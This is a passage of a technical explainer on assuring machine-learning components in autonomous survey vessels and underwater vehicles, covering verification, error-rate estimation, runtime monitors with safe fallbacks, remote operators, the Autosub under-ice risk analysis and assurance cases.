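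A proof about one steering command also does not cover a whole encounter. *Reachability analysis* starts with all the positions and speeds a vessel might have, calculates every state it could reach after one command, and repeats. If the network gives ten commands a second, a one-minute encounter takes 600 steps, and any overestimate in the calculated ranges can grow at each step. Current research is extending these methods towards conditions that matter at sea. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that receive inexact information about their state, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers systems in which a neural network also predicts the motion. For a survey vessel, the second kind of proof would still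 depend on how well the learned model matched the real hull.

Scale remains the main obstacle to formally verifying learned policies. Senczyszyn and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such verification faces "severe scalability challenges" and usually requires simplified policies. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports an older example, in which a verifier called AI2 checked small changes to one image for each of four image-recognition networks. The verifier could not prove any of the four safe, but a failed proof is not evidence that a network is dangerous. By statistical sampling, the team estimated that one network mislabelled 42% of the changed images, while the other three did so less than once in a billion billion.

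The survey vessel's developers could realistically try to prove a narrow property of a small steering network, for example that it never commands a turn towards a ship close on the starboard side. A proof covering everything from the camera images to the vessel's path through real waves is much less realistic.

Retraining the network invalidates a proof about its parameters, but developers can rerun the verifier on the new release at far less cost than another sea trial. A proof that covers all permitted settings remains valid while the vessel adapts within them. Developers can also prove a property of a separate layer that blocks unsafe commands during operation. This proof can remain valid after retraining if it holds for every command the network could issue. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) addresses how to guarantee that a learned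 controller will obey traffic rules, although any guarantee depends on how precisely engineers can express those rules.

### How often a learned component makes mistakes

Most networks will make some mistakes, so it is often impossible to prove that a network makes none. Dong and colleagues instead estimate how often a classifier, a network that assigns labels such as "buoy" or "ship", gets the label wrong. This suits the owner's target, which is also a rate. Their model extends one that Xingyu Zhao and others introduced in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). It calculates the *probability of misclassification per random input* (pmi) with the same weighted sum used for the probability of failure per scenario.

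The model divides all possible inputs into small cells, which replace the types of encounter. For each cell, w is the probability that the next input in operation falls inside it, and p is the probability that the network mislabels an input from it.

1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same label. To choose the size, engineers measure the smallest distance between recorded examples with different labels.
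2. Estimate w from data that represent the operational profile. The method spreads a little probability around each recorded example and adds up the results.
3. Estimate p by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong labels.
4. Multiply w by p for each cell, add the results, and combine the uncertainties to get an upper limit.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated pmi was 0.0049 when they weighted the cells by the operational profile, compared with 0.0030 if every cell had equal weight. The network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were common, so ignoring the operational profile would have underestimated the pmi considerably.

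Images have too many possible cells to list, so Dong and colleagues train another network to compress each image into a few numbers. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers, then sample small regions around the recorded images and take a weighted average of the regions' error rates.

### The simulated underwater vehicle

They applied this version to an AUV that inspects underwater equipment and then docks by itself. The vehicle was a simulated BlueROV2 in a simulated wave tank containing six kinds of object. Its detection network received images of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour channels, and the team compressed each image to eight numbers for the profile. They set the radius of each test region at 0.06.

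They compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one given *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. The table gives each network's average precision on test images. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
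| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.854 |

Adversarial training lowered the score for every object, but it also lowered the estimated pmi. The team published the pmi estimates for this vehicle only as a graph, but their results on a standard set of small photographs show how both can happen. In those results, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but reduced the pmi from 31.5% to 9.7%, because the network classified slightly altered images much more accurately.

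A network with a lower pmi is not necessarily better for the vehicle. Precision fell most for the docking cage, which the vehicle has to find at the end of every mission. On a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, mean precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training may reduce reliability when it lowers accuracy this much.

The underwater results also come entirely from simulation, so they provide little evidence about performance in murky water or with a fouled lens. Even with real images, the model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the data represent the operational profile, although developers often collect equal numbers of training images for each object. It also treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely. For cells that contain no recorded examples, the basic version takes the network's majority answer as the correct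 label. If the network mistakes every image in such a cell for something else, the model counts it as perfectly reliable there.

An assessor then has to convert errors per image into failures per hour. Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which an object becomes visible, because consecutive images are too similar to be independent. At one encounter every two hours, the survey vessel has 5,000 such images in 10,000 hours. With a pmi of 0.0001, the camera system would mislabel a ship about once in 20,000 hours. Some of those mistakes would be harmless because the radar would also detect the ship. But the camera system can also place a ship in the wrong position, notice it too late or lose track of it, and the model does not yet cover these errors. Dong and colleagues use fault trees to connect a component's errors to failures of the whole vehicle, so the assessor again needs reliability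 data on the other parts.

The method applies to networks that are fixed after training. If the operator retrains the network, the cells and the profile may still be usable, but the operator must estimate the error rates again. In the photograph experiment, the calculation took about 6.7 seconds per region, so 25,000 regions would take roughly two days if processed one after another. An operator could easily do that once a year, but a network that learns on board would have changed long before the calculation finished.

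### Evidence about data and training

Developers can also show how they made the network, including where the data came from, who checked the labels, what the training rewarded and which versions they rejected. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) explain in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a model's performance depends on its training data and environment, and that a good score on test data can create too much confidence if future conditions differ.

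Suppose the survey vessel's camera records ten images a second, and the developers assign the images at random to training and testing. Almost every test image then has a near-duplicate in the training set. The network might score 99% on this test but only 90% on images from days it has never seen. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for test data separate from the learning data. An assessor can check this from a record of which days went into each set. A record of wave heights might also show that only three of 1,000 training encounters took place in waves above 1.2 m, although the owner's claim covers waves up to 1.5 m.

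Critics of this kind of evidence object that a good process does not show that the product is good. A team can follow every procedure and still produce a network that turns the wrong way in fog. Training usually involves chance, so the same process can also produce different networks, as Sitorus and colleagues showed by repeating their training runs. If assessors accept paperwork in place of performance, developers have a reason to focus on the paperwork.

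Defenders can accept all this and still argue that nobody can interpret the test results without knowing the process. A score of 99% means much less if the training and test images are near-duplicates, and the accuracy of the pmi calculation depends on the data behind its operational profile. A process with a good record can also add a little to the prior confidence used in conservative Bayesian inference.

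The reply is convincing for records that rule out a specific mistake, but much less so for a certificate that the company has a quality procedure. Even the specific records are better at exposing problems than at proving safety. For example, a record of only three training encounters in rough water clearly reveals too few, but a record of 300 would not show that the network had learned the right lesson from them.

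When the operator retrains the network ashore, the procedure can stay the same, but the new data need their own checks. On-board learning makes checking harder because the vessel may learn from a faulty compass before anyone has seen the readings. The developers would have to build the checks into the vessel and show that those checks reject bad data without rejecting data from the unusual conditions the vessel most needs to learn from.

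## Monitoring the system in service and falling back safely

The survey vessel will probably meet situations at sea that engineers did not foresee, however carefully they analyse the steering network before release. They can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the system during operation and can trigger a safer action. The network then needs much less testing, because it no longer has to meet the owner's target alone. But this reduction in testing is justified only if the monitor catches the mistakes that this particular network makes, and those mistakes can change whenever the network learns.

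### Two controllers and a switch

In Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, a learned controller steers the vessel in normal operation. A monitor switches to a simpler, thoroughly verified controller before the vessel reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for protection in service, because work at the design stage cannot guarantee that a learning system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

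Fighter aircraft already carry a system that works in much the same way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a tight turn and the F-16 went into a dive. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Auto GCAS needed only the aircraft's position and motion, a map of the terrain, and a standard manoeuvre that would still work. It needed no model of how the main controller, in this case a human pilot, would behave.

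Simplex suits learning systems because the monitor and backup controller can stay fixed while the main controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor and backup again after such a change, and that verifying them does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. The survey vessel's operator could therefore retrain the network every winter without replacing either. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

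The backup controller does not always need to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation. In one case study, their architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands.

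Other designs adjust the learned controller's commands instead of switching to a different controller. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) describes such a filter for a simulated ship. In 300 simulations of realistic scenarios, the filter failed to prevent three collisions. Its safety margins also sometimes held the ship back when a feasible path existed. Many of the runs may have contained no dangerous command, so these results do not establish what share of dangerous commands the filter missed.

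### Switching before it is too late

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between allowed states and recoverable states. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. A monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle within its limits.

Suppose the survey vessel's backup controller slows the boat to a standstill and then holds its position. If the boat is travelling at 2 metres per second and can slow by 0.1 metres per second every second, stopping takes 20 seconds and covers

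v² / (2a) = 2² / (2 × 0.1) = 20 m

To stay at least 20 m from a moored boat straight ahead, the vessel has to start slowing when it is 40 m away.

The monitor also needs time to work. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) calculated in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that a monitor taking readings at fixed intervals has to look ahead by the recovery time plus two intervals, and finish each check within one interval. With readings every two seconds, the survey vessel's monitor must look 24 seconds ahead. The boat may travel another 8 m before the backup controller acts, so the monitor has to switch at 48 m. The method does not require access to the learned controller.

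If weed on the thrusters halves the vessel's deceleration, its stopping distance doubles to 40 m. A monitor still set to switch at 48 m would then let the vessel come to rest against the moored boat. The operator therefore has to review the switching distance after damage or a change of payload, even though retraining the network does not affect it. The monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the vessel's current state instead of using a fixed distance. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a simulation is easier to update, but its predictions may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

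The designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it resumes as soon as the boat is 49 m away, it may steer straight back towards the danger, causing the boat to switch repeatedly between the two controllers. A *latched* design avoids this by keeping the backup controller in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear course or an operator's approval.

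### Fault monitors

A monitor that checks distance and speed responds to danger directly, but monitors that look for faults can give earlier warning. The University of York's *Verification of understanding requirements* describes a sea trial of a fault monitor on an underwater glider off Mallorca in July 2021. The monitor, a neural network trained on data from other gliders, correctly detected the simulated loss of a wing and a sideways tilt that the team created by adjusting the ballast. Towards the end of the trial, several wrong ballast settings put the glider in a state that never occurs on normal missions, and the network mostly labelled it as either healthy or tilted.

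One remedy is to add a second check that rejects doubtful diagnoses. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) tested this on a simulated BlueROV2 with six thrusters. The system repeated the diagnosis and the check every second.

1. A neural network read the commands to the thrusters, their actual speeds and the commanded change of heading. It then reported either normal operation or a particular faulty thruster and roughly how much power it had lost.
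2. An *assurance monitor* compared the readings with training examples to measure how well they fitted the network's answer and how poorly they fitted the alternatives.
3. If the combined score was too low, the system rejected the diagnosis and carried on as if nothing was wrong.
4. If it accepted a diagnosis of mild damage to a horizontal thruster, it reduced the power of the matching thruster to keep the vehicle balanced. If the damage was severe, it switched both off.

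The team trained the system on 349 simulated runs and tested it on 60 new missions with a thruster fault. The vehicle failed to finish 27 of the missions without the system and six with it. On average, the system responded 2.42 seconds after the fault began. All six unfinished missions involved severe damage to a rear thruster, which the system diagnosed within about two seconds. The vehicle still could not finish in time after switching off both rear thrusters, so a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a successful recovery.

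Stojcsics and colleagues report that the assurance monitor raised recall from 84.05% to 98.37% while rejecting 12.54% of diagnoses. The two recall figures appear to measure different things. The published percentages are consistent if the first is the share of diagnoses that were correct and the second is the share of correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. On that reading, out of every 100 diagnoses, 84 were correct and 16 were wrong, and the monitor rejected about one of the correct ones and 11 of the wrong ones. It therefore caught about 70% of the network's mistakes, which is useful but much less impressive than 98%.

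### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A vessel can also get into trouble when every part is working, for instance in a current stronger than any in its training data. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes a detector for unfamiliar states, whether a fault or the environment causes them. It uses a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the vessel that receives data from the real one. One neural network uses the last 60 seconds of data to predict the vessel's motion over the next 60. Another compresses each predicted state and then reconstructs it. Because this second network was trained only on normal operation, it reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the average error in training by more than three standard deviations.

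The detector was tested on five simulated vessels, from a 32 kg AUV to a 175 m container ship, with added disturbances lasting two minutes. The comparison used the setting at which the detector flagged about 95% of the disturbed states, and measured how many normal states it correctly left unflagged.

| Disturbance | Normal states correctly left alone |
|---|---|
| Current raised from 0.5 to 0.65 metres per second | More than 99% |
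| False position readings | 83% to 99% |
| Extreme rudder angles | 65% to 99% |

The ranges reflect differences between vessels and levels of disturbance. The result for currents is excellent, but it covers only one size of increase and three of the vessels. At the low end of the range for rudder angles, the detector would raise a false alarm on about a third of normal states. Isaku and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may perform poorly in conditions far from its training data.

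A detector of this kind flags unfamiliar situations, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. The survey vessel's network might turn the wrong way in an ordinary encounter, and the detector might not flag it. If retraining changes how the network steers, a detector trained on the old behaviour may also treat the change as abnormal. The operator then has to retrain the detector too, so the protecting part no longer stays fixed.

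### The two-channel calculation

Suppose the survey vessel's learned controller gives a dangerous command at most once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one in ten of those commands. The rate of dangerous failures is then at most

(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 10) = 1 per 10,000 hours

This meets the owner's target. A miss here is any dangerous command that leads to a dangerous failure, whether the monitor did not detect it, switched too late, or switched to a backup controller that could not handle the situation.

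Showing the first figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command. Showing the second takes 29 consecutive detections of representative dangerous commands, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Each result leaves up to 5% doubt, so the owner can be at least 90% confident in both together. To be 95% confident in both, the owner would need about 3,700 such hours and 36 consecutive detections.

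This is far less than the 30,000 hours needed to test the whole vessel directly, but still 15 times as long as the planned sea trial. Hours with a dangerous command do not count as clean even if the monitor prevents an accident, so someone has to examine every intervention and decide whether the network's command was dangerous or the monitor raised a false alarm.

### When learning makes the monitor less effective

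The calculation holds only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the controller's real errors than the errors in the test. Testers cannot easily collect 29 real errors at sea, because a controller that makes one per 1,000 hours would take about 29,000 hours to produce them. If they invent errors instead, such as a sudden full turn towards another boat, the monitor may detect these much more easily than real ones.

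In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call the two-channel solution "illusory" when the controller keeps learning, because a monitor's success rate depends on the controller it protects. They tested this with simulated cars, pairing one unchanging monitor that could trigger emergency braking with five versions of a learned driver from successive stages of training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the runs with it.

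Between the second and fifth versions, the crashes that the driver would have caused on its own fell from an average of 0.60 per kilometre to 0.42. But in the lightest traffic, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%. Over all traffic levels, the complete car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre after the extra training. Assuming that the monitor still worked as well as before would have led to a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

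These cars drove so badly that the figures mean little for a mature vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common.

An improved controller can make a monitor less effective without making the whole system more dangerous. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray, while a fixed AI model judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some failures, the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The AI model wrongly accepted 50.0% of these after training, compared with 31.1% for an untrained controller, because the cube was more often below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under it. But these failures became much rarer, so the model wrongly accepted them in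 only 0.9% of all attempts, down from 5.0%.

Retraining could produce either result, as a hypothetical calculation for the survey vessel shows. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of errors near large ships, which show up well on radar, and 50% of errors near kayaks, which barely show up.

| Steering network | Errors near ships per 10,000 hours | Errors near kayaks per 10,000 hours | Share missed | Missed errors per 10,000 hours |
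|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0 | 9 | 1 | 7% | 0.68 |
| Release 1.1, if errors near kayaks stay the same | 1 | 1 | 26% | 0.52 |
| Release 1.1, if errors near kayaks increase | 1 | 3 | 38% | 1.52 |

In both cases, release 1.1 makes far fewer errors than release 1.0, but the monitor misses a larger share of the errors that remain. The vessel becomes safer in one case and fails to meet its target in the other. An assessor who looked only at the network's total errors would approve release 1.1 in both cases.

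This seems to conflict with the claim by Hobbs and colleagues that a fully assured protection system works with any main controller. Their guarantee depends on the monitor having correct information and an accurate model of the vehicle. When a monitor misses a hazard at sea, it will often be because that information is incomplete, as when a kayak gives no radar echo, and the main controller affects how often the vessel gets close to such hazards.

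Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change. For the survey vessel, developers can do much of this in simulation. A network that gives one dangerous command per 1,000 hours gives one per 500 encounters, so 15,000 random encounters should produce about 30. The monitor test requires almost exactly that many, and these errors come from the new release itself. However, the simulator has to reproduce the monitor's blind spots, because otherwise the simulated radar will always detect the kayaks that the real radar can miss.

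Giving the monitor different sensors from the network also helps. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating the same computation leaves a system vulnerable to faults that the copies share, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. If the survey vessel's network, monitor and backup controller all use the same compass, one bad reading can make all three fail.

### The cost of false alarms

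A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it checks the survey vessel every second and correctly classifies 99% of normal seconds, it will wrongly flag 36 seconds in every hour of normal operation. The developers could require an alarm to last ten seconds before the monitor acts, but a vessel moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 20 metres during that delay.

The two-channel calculation ignores the accidents that false alarms can cause. Suppose the monitor switches unnecessarily once every 50 hours, and one in every 1,000 of these switches causes a dangerous failure, perhaps because the boat slows suddenly in front of a ferry. This adds 0.2 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours. The original calculation left no margin, so the new total of 1.2 would exceed the owner's target.

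Adding monitors usually causes more interruptions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) added two monitors to a vision system for landing aircraft, one for conditions outside the operational design domain and one for unfamiliar images. The measure of remaining hazard fell from 0.202 to 0.127, but the measure of lost availability rose from 0 to 0.275. A survey boat with similar losses might be safer but too unreliable to finish its work.

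People also stop trusting a system that interrupts them for no reason. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The survey vessel's owner may balance these priorities differently in open water, where an unnecessary stop wastes a few minutes, than at the edge of the shipping lane.

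### When stopping is not safe

Stopping the car is a relatively simple fallback for many emergencies on the road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a car's minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", but adds that this is not a safe state if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This qualification matters more at sea, because a boat keeps moving after its engines stop. In a current of 0.5 metres per second, the survey vessel would drift 900 metres in half an hour, possibly into the shipping lane or onto rocks.

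Holding position is safer than drifting, but it requires working thrusters and a reliable position, and the vessel may have switched to its backup controller because it lost one of these. The vessel therefore needs several fallback states. With all thrusters working, it might move slowly away from the lane. With one thruster, it might head for shallow water and anchor. With no propulsion, it can only show the correct signals, call for help and, if the depth allows, drop anchor. The monitor has to select one of these states using information that may be faulty.

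Designers can make the choice of fallback manoeuvre easier to test by limiting the options. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that after an alert, an autonomous vessel should choose only from short manoeuvres that people have approved in advance, or hold its position. The operator can override the manoeuvre immediately, and the software never changes the overall voyage plan. An assessor can test each permitted manoeuvre in traffic, in waves and with a damaged thruster.

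Underwater vehicles often surface when something goes wrong. In the BlueROV2 study, the vehicle surfaced if its battery ran low or a sensor failed. Under ice, a vehicle that tried to surface would be trapped against the ice, unable to get a satellite position or radio for help. It may have to return to open water instead, so its backup controller has to navigate, avoid obstacles and manage the battery. That controller is much harder to verify than one that only has to bring the vehicle up.

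The point of no return may also come sooner than expected. Suppose an AUV travels under the ice at 1.5 metres per second through the water, with a current of 0.5 metres per second behind it. It covers 2 metres per second on the way in and 1 on the way back, so with 12 hours of battery it has to turn round after four hours, rather than the six it would have in still water. If the monitor ignored the current, it would switch to the backup controller too late for the vehicle to get home, even if that controller worked perfectly.

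How a vehicle should respond to losing communications depends on its type. An AUV is often out of contact for hours, so it should not abandon its mission each time. A closely supervised surface vessel depends on its communications link, so it must enter a fallback state on its own once the link has been down for a fixed time. That state must not rely on the link, for example by requiring an operator to choose where the vessel goes.

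### The remote operator as a last resort

The MASS Code calls for people to be able to take over, and an experienced operator may understand a situation that no monitor was designed to detect. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes between remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, and remote supervision, in which the operator watches and intervenes only when necessary. Supervision lets one person look after several vessels, but that person may know little about any one of them when an alarm sounds.

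Suppose a fishing boat approaches the survey vessel at 6 metres per second, and the operator needs 35 seconds to notice the alarm, understand the situation and send a command. If the avoidance turn takes another 15 seconds, the fishing boat covers 300 m before the turn is complete. With an automatic backup controller that reacts within five seconds, the boat covers at most 120 m. An alarm raised when the boat is 200 m away is therefore early enough for the backup controller but too late for the operator.

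Frequent false alarms make a quick response less likely, and after weeks of them even a conscientious operator may slow down. If each vessel has one false alarm per 50 hours and one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, the operator gets about 20 false alarms for every real one.

The owner should therefore count on the operator to take over only in situations that develop slowly, such as a failing battery or a gradual drift towards the coast. Even then, the owner needs evidence from unannounced drills with realistic workloads and poor radio links, because a successful takeover in an expected drill mainly shows that the operator can steer the boat.

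## Combining the evidence and releasing the system in stages

The survey vessel's owner now has results from simulated encounters and a 200-hour sea trial, along with a hazard analysis and a tested monitor. None of these alone shows that the vessel meets its target, so someone has to combine them and decide whether the vessel may sail, and with what restrictions. Engineers at NOC, the oceanography centre that later tested Autosub 5, faced a similar decision when they planned to send an underwater vehicle beneath an Antarctic glacier.

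### Autosub under the ice

On 16 February 2005, NOC lost its vehicle Autosub2 beneath 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf (Griffiths and Trembanis, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*). The inquiry recommended a reliability analysis before any later campaign. The next vehicle, Autosub3, was due to explore the water beneath Pine Island Glacier in January 2009.

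Autosub3 had never been under an ice shelf, so its engineers had no data on losses there. They had a record of 63 faults, most of them harmless in open water. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) estimates the probability of losing the vehicle from this record.

1. They listed each fault and how far into the mission it occurred.
2. They asked outside experts how likely the same fault would be to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The experts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.
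3. They averaged the answers, giving more weight to the confident ones.
4. They calculated the chance S(r) that the vehicle survives to distance r.
5. They applied the result to each planned mission and combined the missions.

The fourth step uses the formula

S(r) = (1 − P₁/n₁) × (1 − P₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each fault that occurred before distance r. P is the experts' probability that the fault causes a loss, and n is the number of missions that had reached that distance. If 20 missions reached 50 km and one then had a fault with a 40% chance of causing a loss, the factor is 1 − 0.4/20, or 0.98.

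The experts disagreed widely. For a fault that sent the vehicle off in an uncontrolled direction, their estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. The weighted average was 48%, but another standard way of combining the answers gave 24%. Brito and colleagues rejected the second method because it would let one expert who answered zero overrule everyone else. They also split the experts into optimists and pessimists and calculated the risk separately from each group's estimates.

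NOC's director, as the responsible owner, had set the highest acceptable probability of loss for each of four sets of missions. Setting these limits involved considering the vehicle's cost, its operating costs and the owner's appetite for risk. The first estimates of the probability of loss were far above the limits.

| Planned missions | Owner's limit | First estimate, optimists to pessimists | Open-water run needed before each mission |
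|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26% to 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, 30 km of sea ice | 17% | 40% to 81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53% to 86% | 43 km |
| Full set, 30 km of sea ice | 23% | 64% to 96% | 48 km |

The last column shows the main remedy. Faults tended to appear early in a mission, so the team planned to run the vehicle in open water, where they could recover it, before sending it under ice. The chance of surviving to distance x after reaching distance y is S(x) / S(y). On the optimists' curve, survival fell by about ten percentage points in the first 30 km but by only two in the next 70 km. A vehicle that had completed the first 30 km therefore had about a 98% chance of completing the next 70 km.

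Brito and colleagues lengthened the open-water run until the estimate for each set matched the owner's limit. The published estimates for the full set, 20% without sea ice and 23% with it, are therefore the owner's limits. They also depend on the optimists' answers, and only two of the eight experts in the model were optimists about the ice shelf.

Trials both raised and lowered the estimate. After trials in Norway in 2007, the team removed some motor and actuator faults from the history because they had redesigned the parts, but they added a serious new fault the trials had revealed. In a later calculation, they simulated four more trial missions with one serious fault. With a 25 km open-water run, the estimates for the full set were 33% and 43%, compared with 30% and 39% when they had assumed a series of successful missions. The estimates that matched the limits used the more favourable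 assumption that the missions succeeded.

Removing a repaired fault also assumes the repair works. Brito and Dawson (2020) noted that earlier research had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair works. The assumption is even harder to justify for a retrained network.

### A decision in the middle of the campaign

Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, describe the vehicle's missions at Pine Island. There was no sea ice, and after a test mission in open water, Autosub3 completed three missions that each took it 30 km under the ice shelf and back. On the next mission, it hit the ice 55 km in and damaged its nose, but navigated back to open water. The test mission could not have tested for this hazard because there was no ice overhead.

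The same mission had discovered a 300 m ridge on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Three NOC experts gave the collision a 58% chance of causing a loss if it happened again, and the team added this to the model. The new estimated risk of loss was about 5% for each mission and 9% for both. The director authorised both missions, and the vehicle returned safely from them and from a short test.

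The published curve supports those figures only for a run of 100 km in total, with 48 km in open water and 52 km under the ice. The plan was for about 100 km under the ice. If that distance comes after the 48 km in open water, the same curve gives about 8% for each mission and 15% for the two together. Accepting 15% would have been a different decision, though the director might have made it too.

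The vehicle's return is weak evidence of which estimate was right, since a campaign with a 50% risk of loss succeeds half the time. The studies are more useful as an example of a decision process, in which the owner set a limit, the engineers compared it with an estimate, and they changed the plan when the estimate was too high. However, the survey vessel's owner cannot set a limit the way NOC did, because a collision could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

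### The expert who was too close

In NOC's earlier assessments, Gwyn Griffiths alone judged the faults, although he was closely associated with the team that developed the vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis accepted that this was "clearly open to criticism", but replied that the engineers had run the trials and written the reports separately, and that Griffiths had refined his first estimates in discussion with them. Trembanis considered this approach a strength.

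They responded by recruiting ten experts from outside NOC and collecting their judgements through a formal procedure. For the minimum set without sea ice, Griffiths's estimates had ranged from 33% to 48%, while the outsiders' ranged from 26% to 56%. This gives no sign that he had consistently underestimated the risk, but informed people disagreed more than his range suggested.

The remedy was incomplete because NOC's own experts, including Griffiths, judged the six latest faults, among them the collision that mattered most to the decision in 2009. The review of the outsiders' answers was also lopsided. Brito and colleagues queried only unusually high answers, so they expected the corrections to lower the estimated risk. A fair review would also have queried unusually low answers.

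### An assurance case for the survey vessel

The Autosub model produced one number from one main kind of evidence. The survey vessel's owner has many kinds of evidence and can use an *assurance case* to show how they fit together. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), divides a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. An unsupported claim is an assumption, and the case should label it as one.

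The top claim for the invented vessel is the one its owner wrote before testing, that release 1.0 will have at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours under way in the stated waters and waves. "The vessel is safe" would be too vague to support with evidence. Five sub-claims could support the top claim.

1. The operational profile matches the vessel's real work. The evidence is ship tracks, radar counts and the survey schedule. The claim fails if the tracks omit kayaks and other small boats without transmitters.
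2. The steering network gives a dangerous command at most once per 1,250 hours. The evidence is random simulated encounters and the sea trial. The claim is in doubt if the developers have compared the simulator with the vessel only in waves up to 0.5 m.
3. The monitor and backup controller fail to prevent an accident after at most one in ten of those commands. The evidence is a series of tests with dangerous commands. It is weak if the testers invented commands that are easier to detect than the network's real mistakes.
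4. Everything else causes at most 0.2 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours. This includes broken thrusters, power cuts and unnecessary stops in front of ferries. The evidence is equipment records, fault tests and the hazard analysis, which may have left out the survey computer.
5. The vessel in service is the one the developers tested. The evidence is the record of changes. A technician who fits a heavier sonar without telling anyone defeats the claim.

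The argument also has to show that the sub-claims add up. The second and third allow 0.8 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours, and the fourth allows another 0.2, for a total of exactly one. Writing out the fourth sub-claim shows that the earlier two-channel calculation for the monitor, which used one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, left no allowance for other causes.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason for doubt a *defeater* and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as several dangerous commands logged in a few hundred hours. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the sea trial's observers may have missed half the close passes. The owner can answer this doubt with the results of the support boat's unannounced passes, or make a weaker claim if the observers did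 badly.

Doubts add up across sub-claims just as they do across repeated updates. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, confidence that all five are true is only guaranteed to be at least 75%. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need to be about 99% sure of each. Bloomfield and colleagues describe methods for calculating confidence through a whole case as a research topic. In practice, reviewers often just judge that no significant doubt remains.

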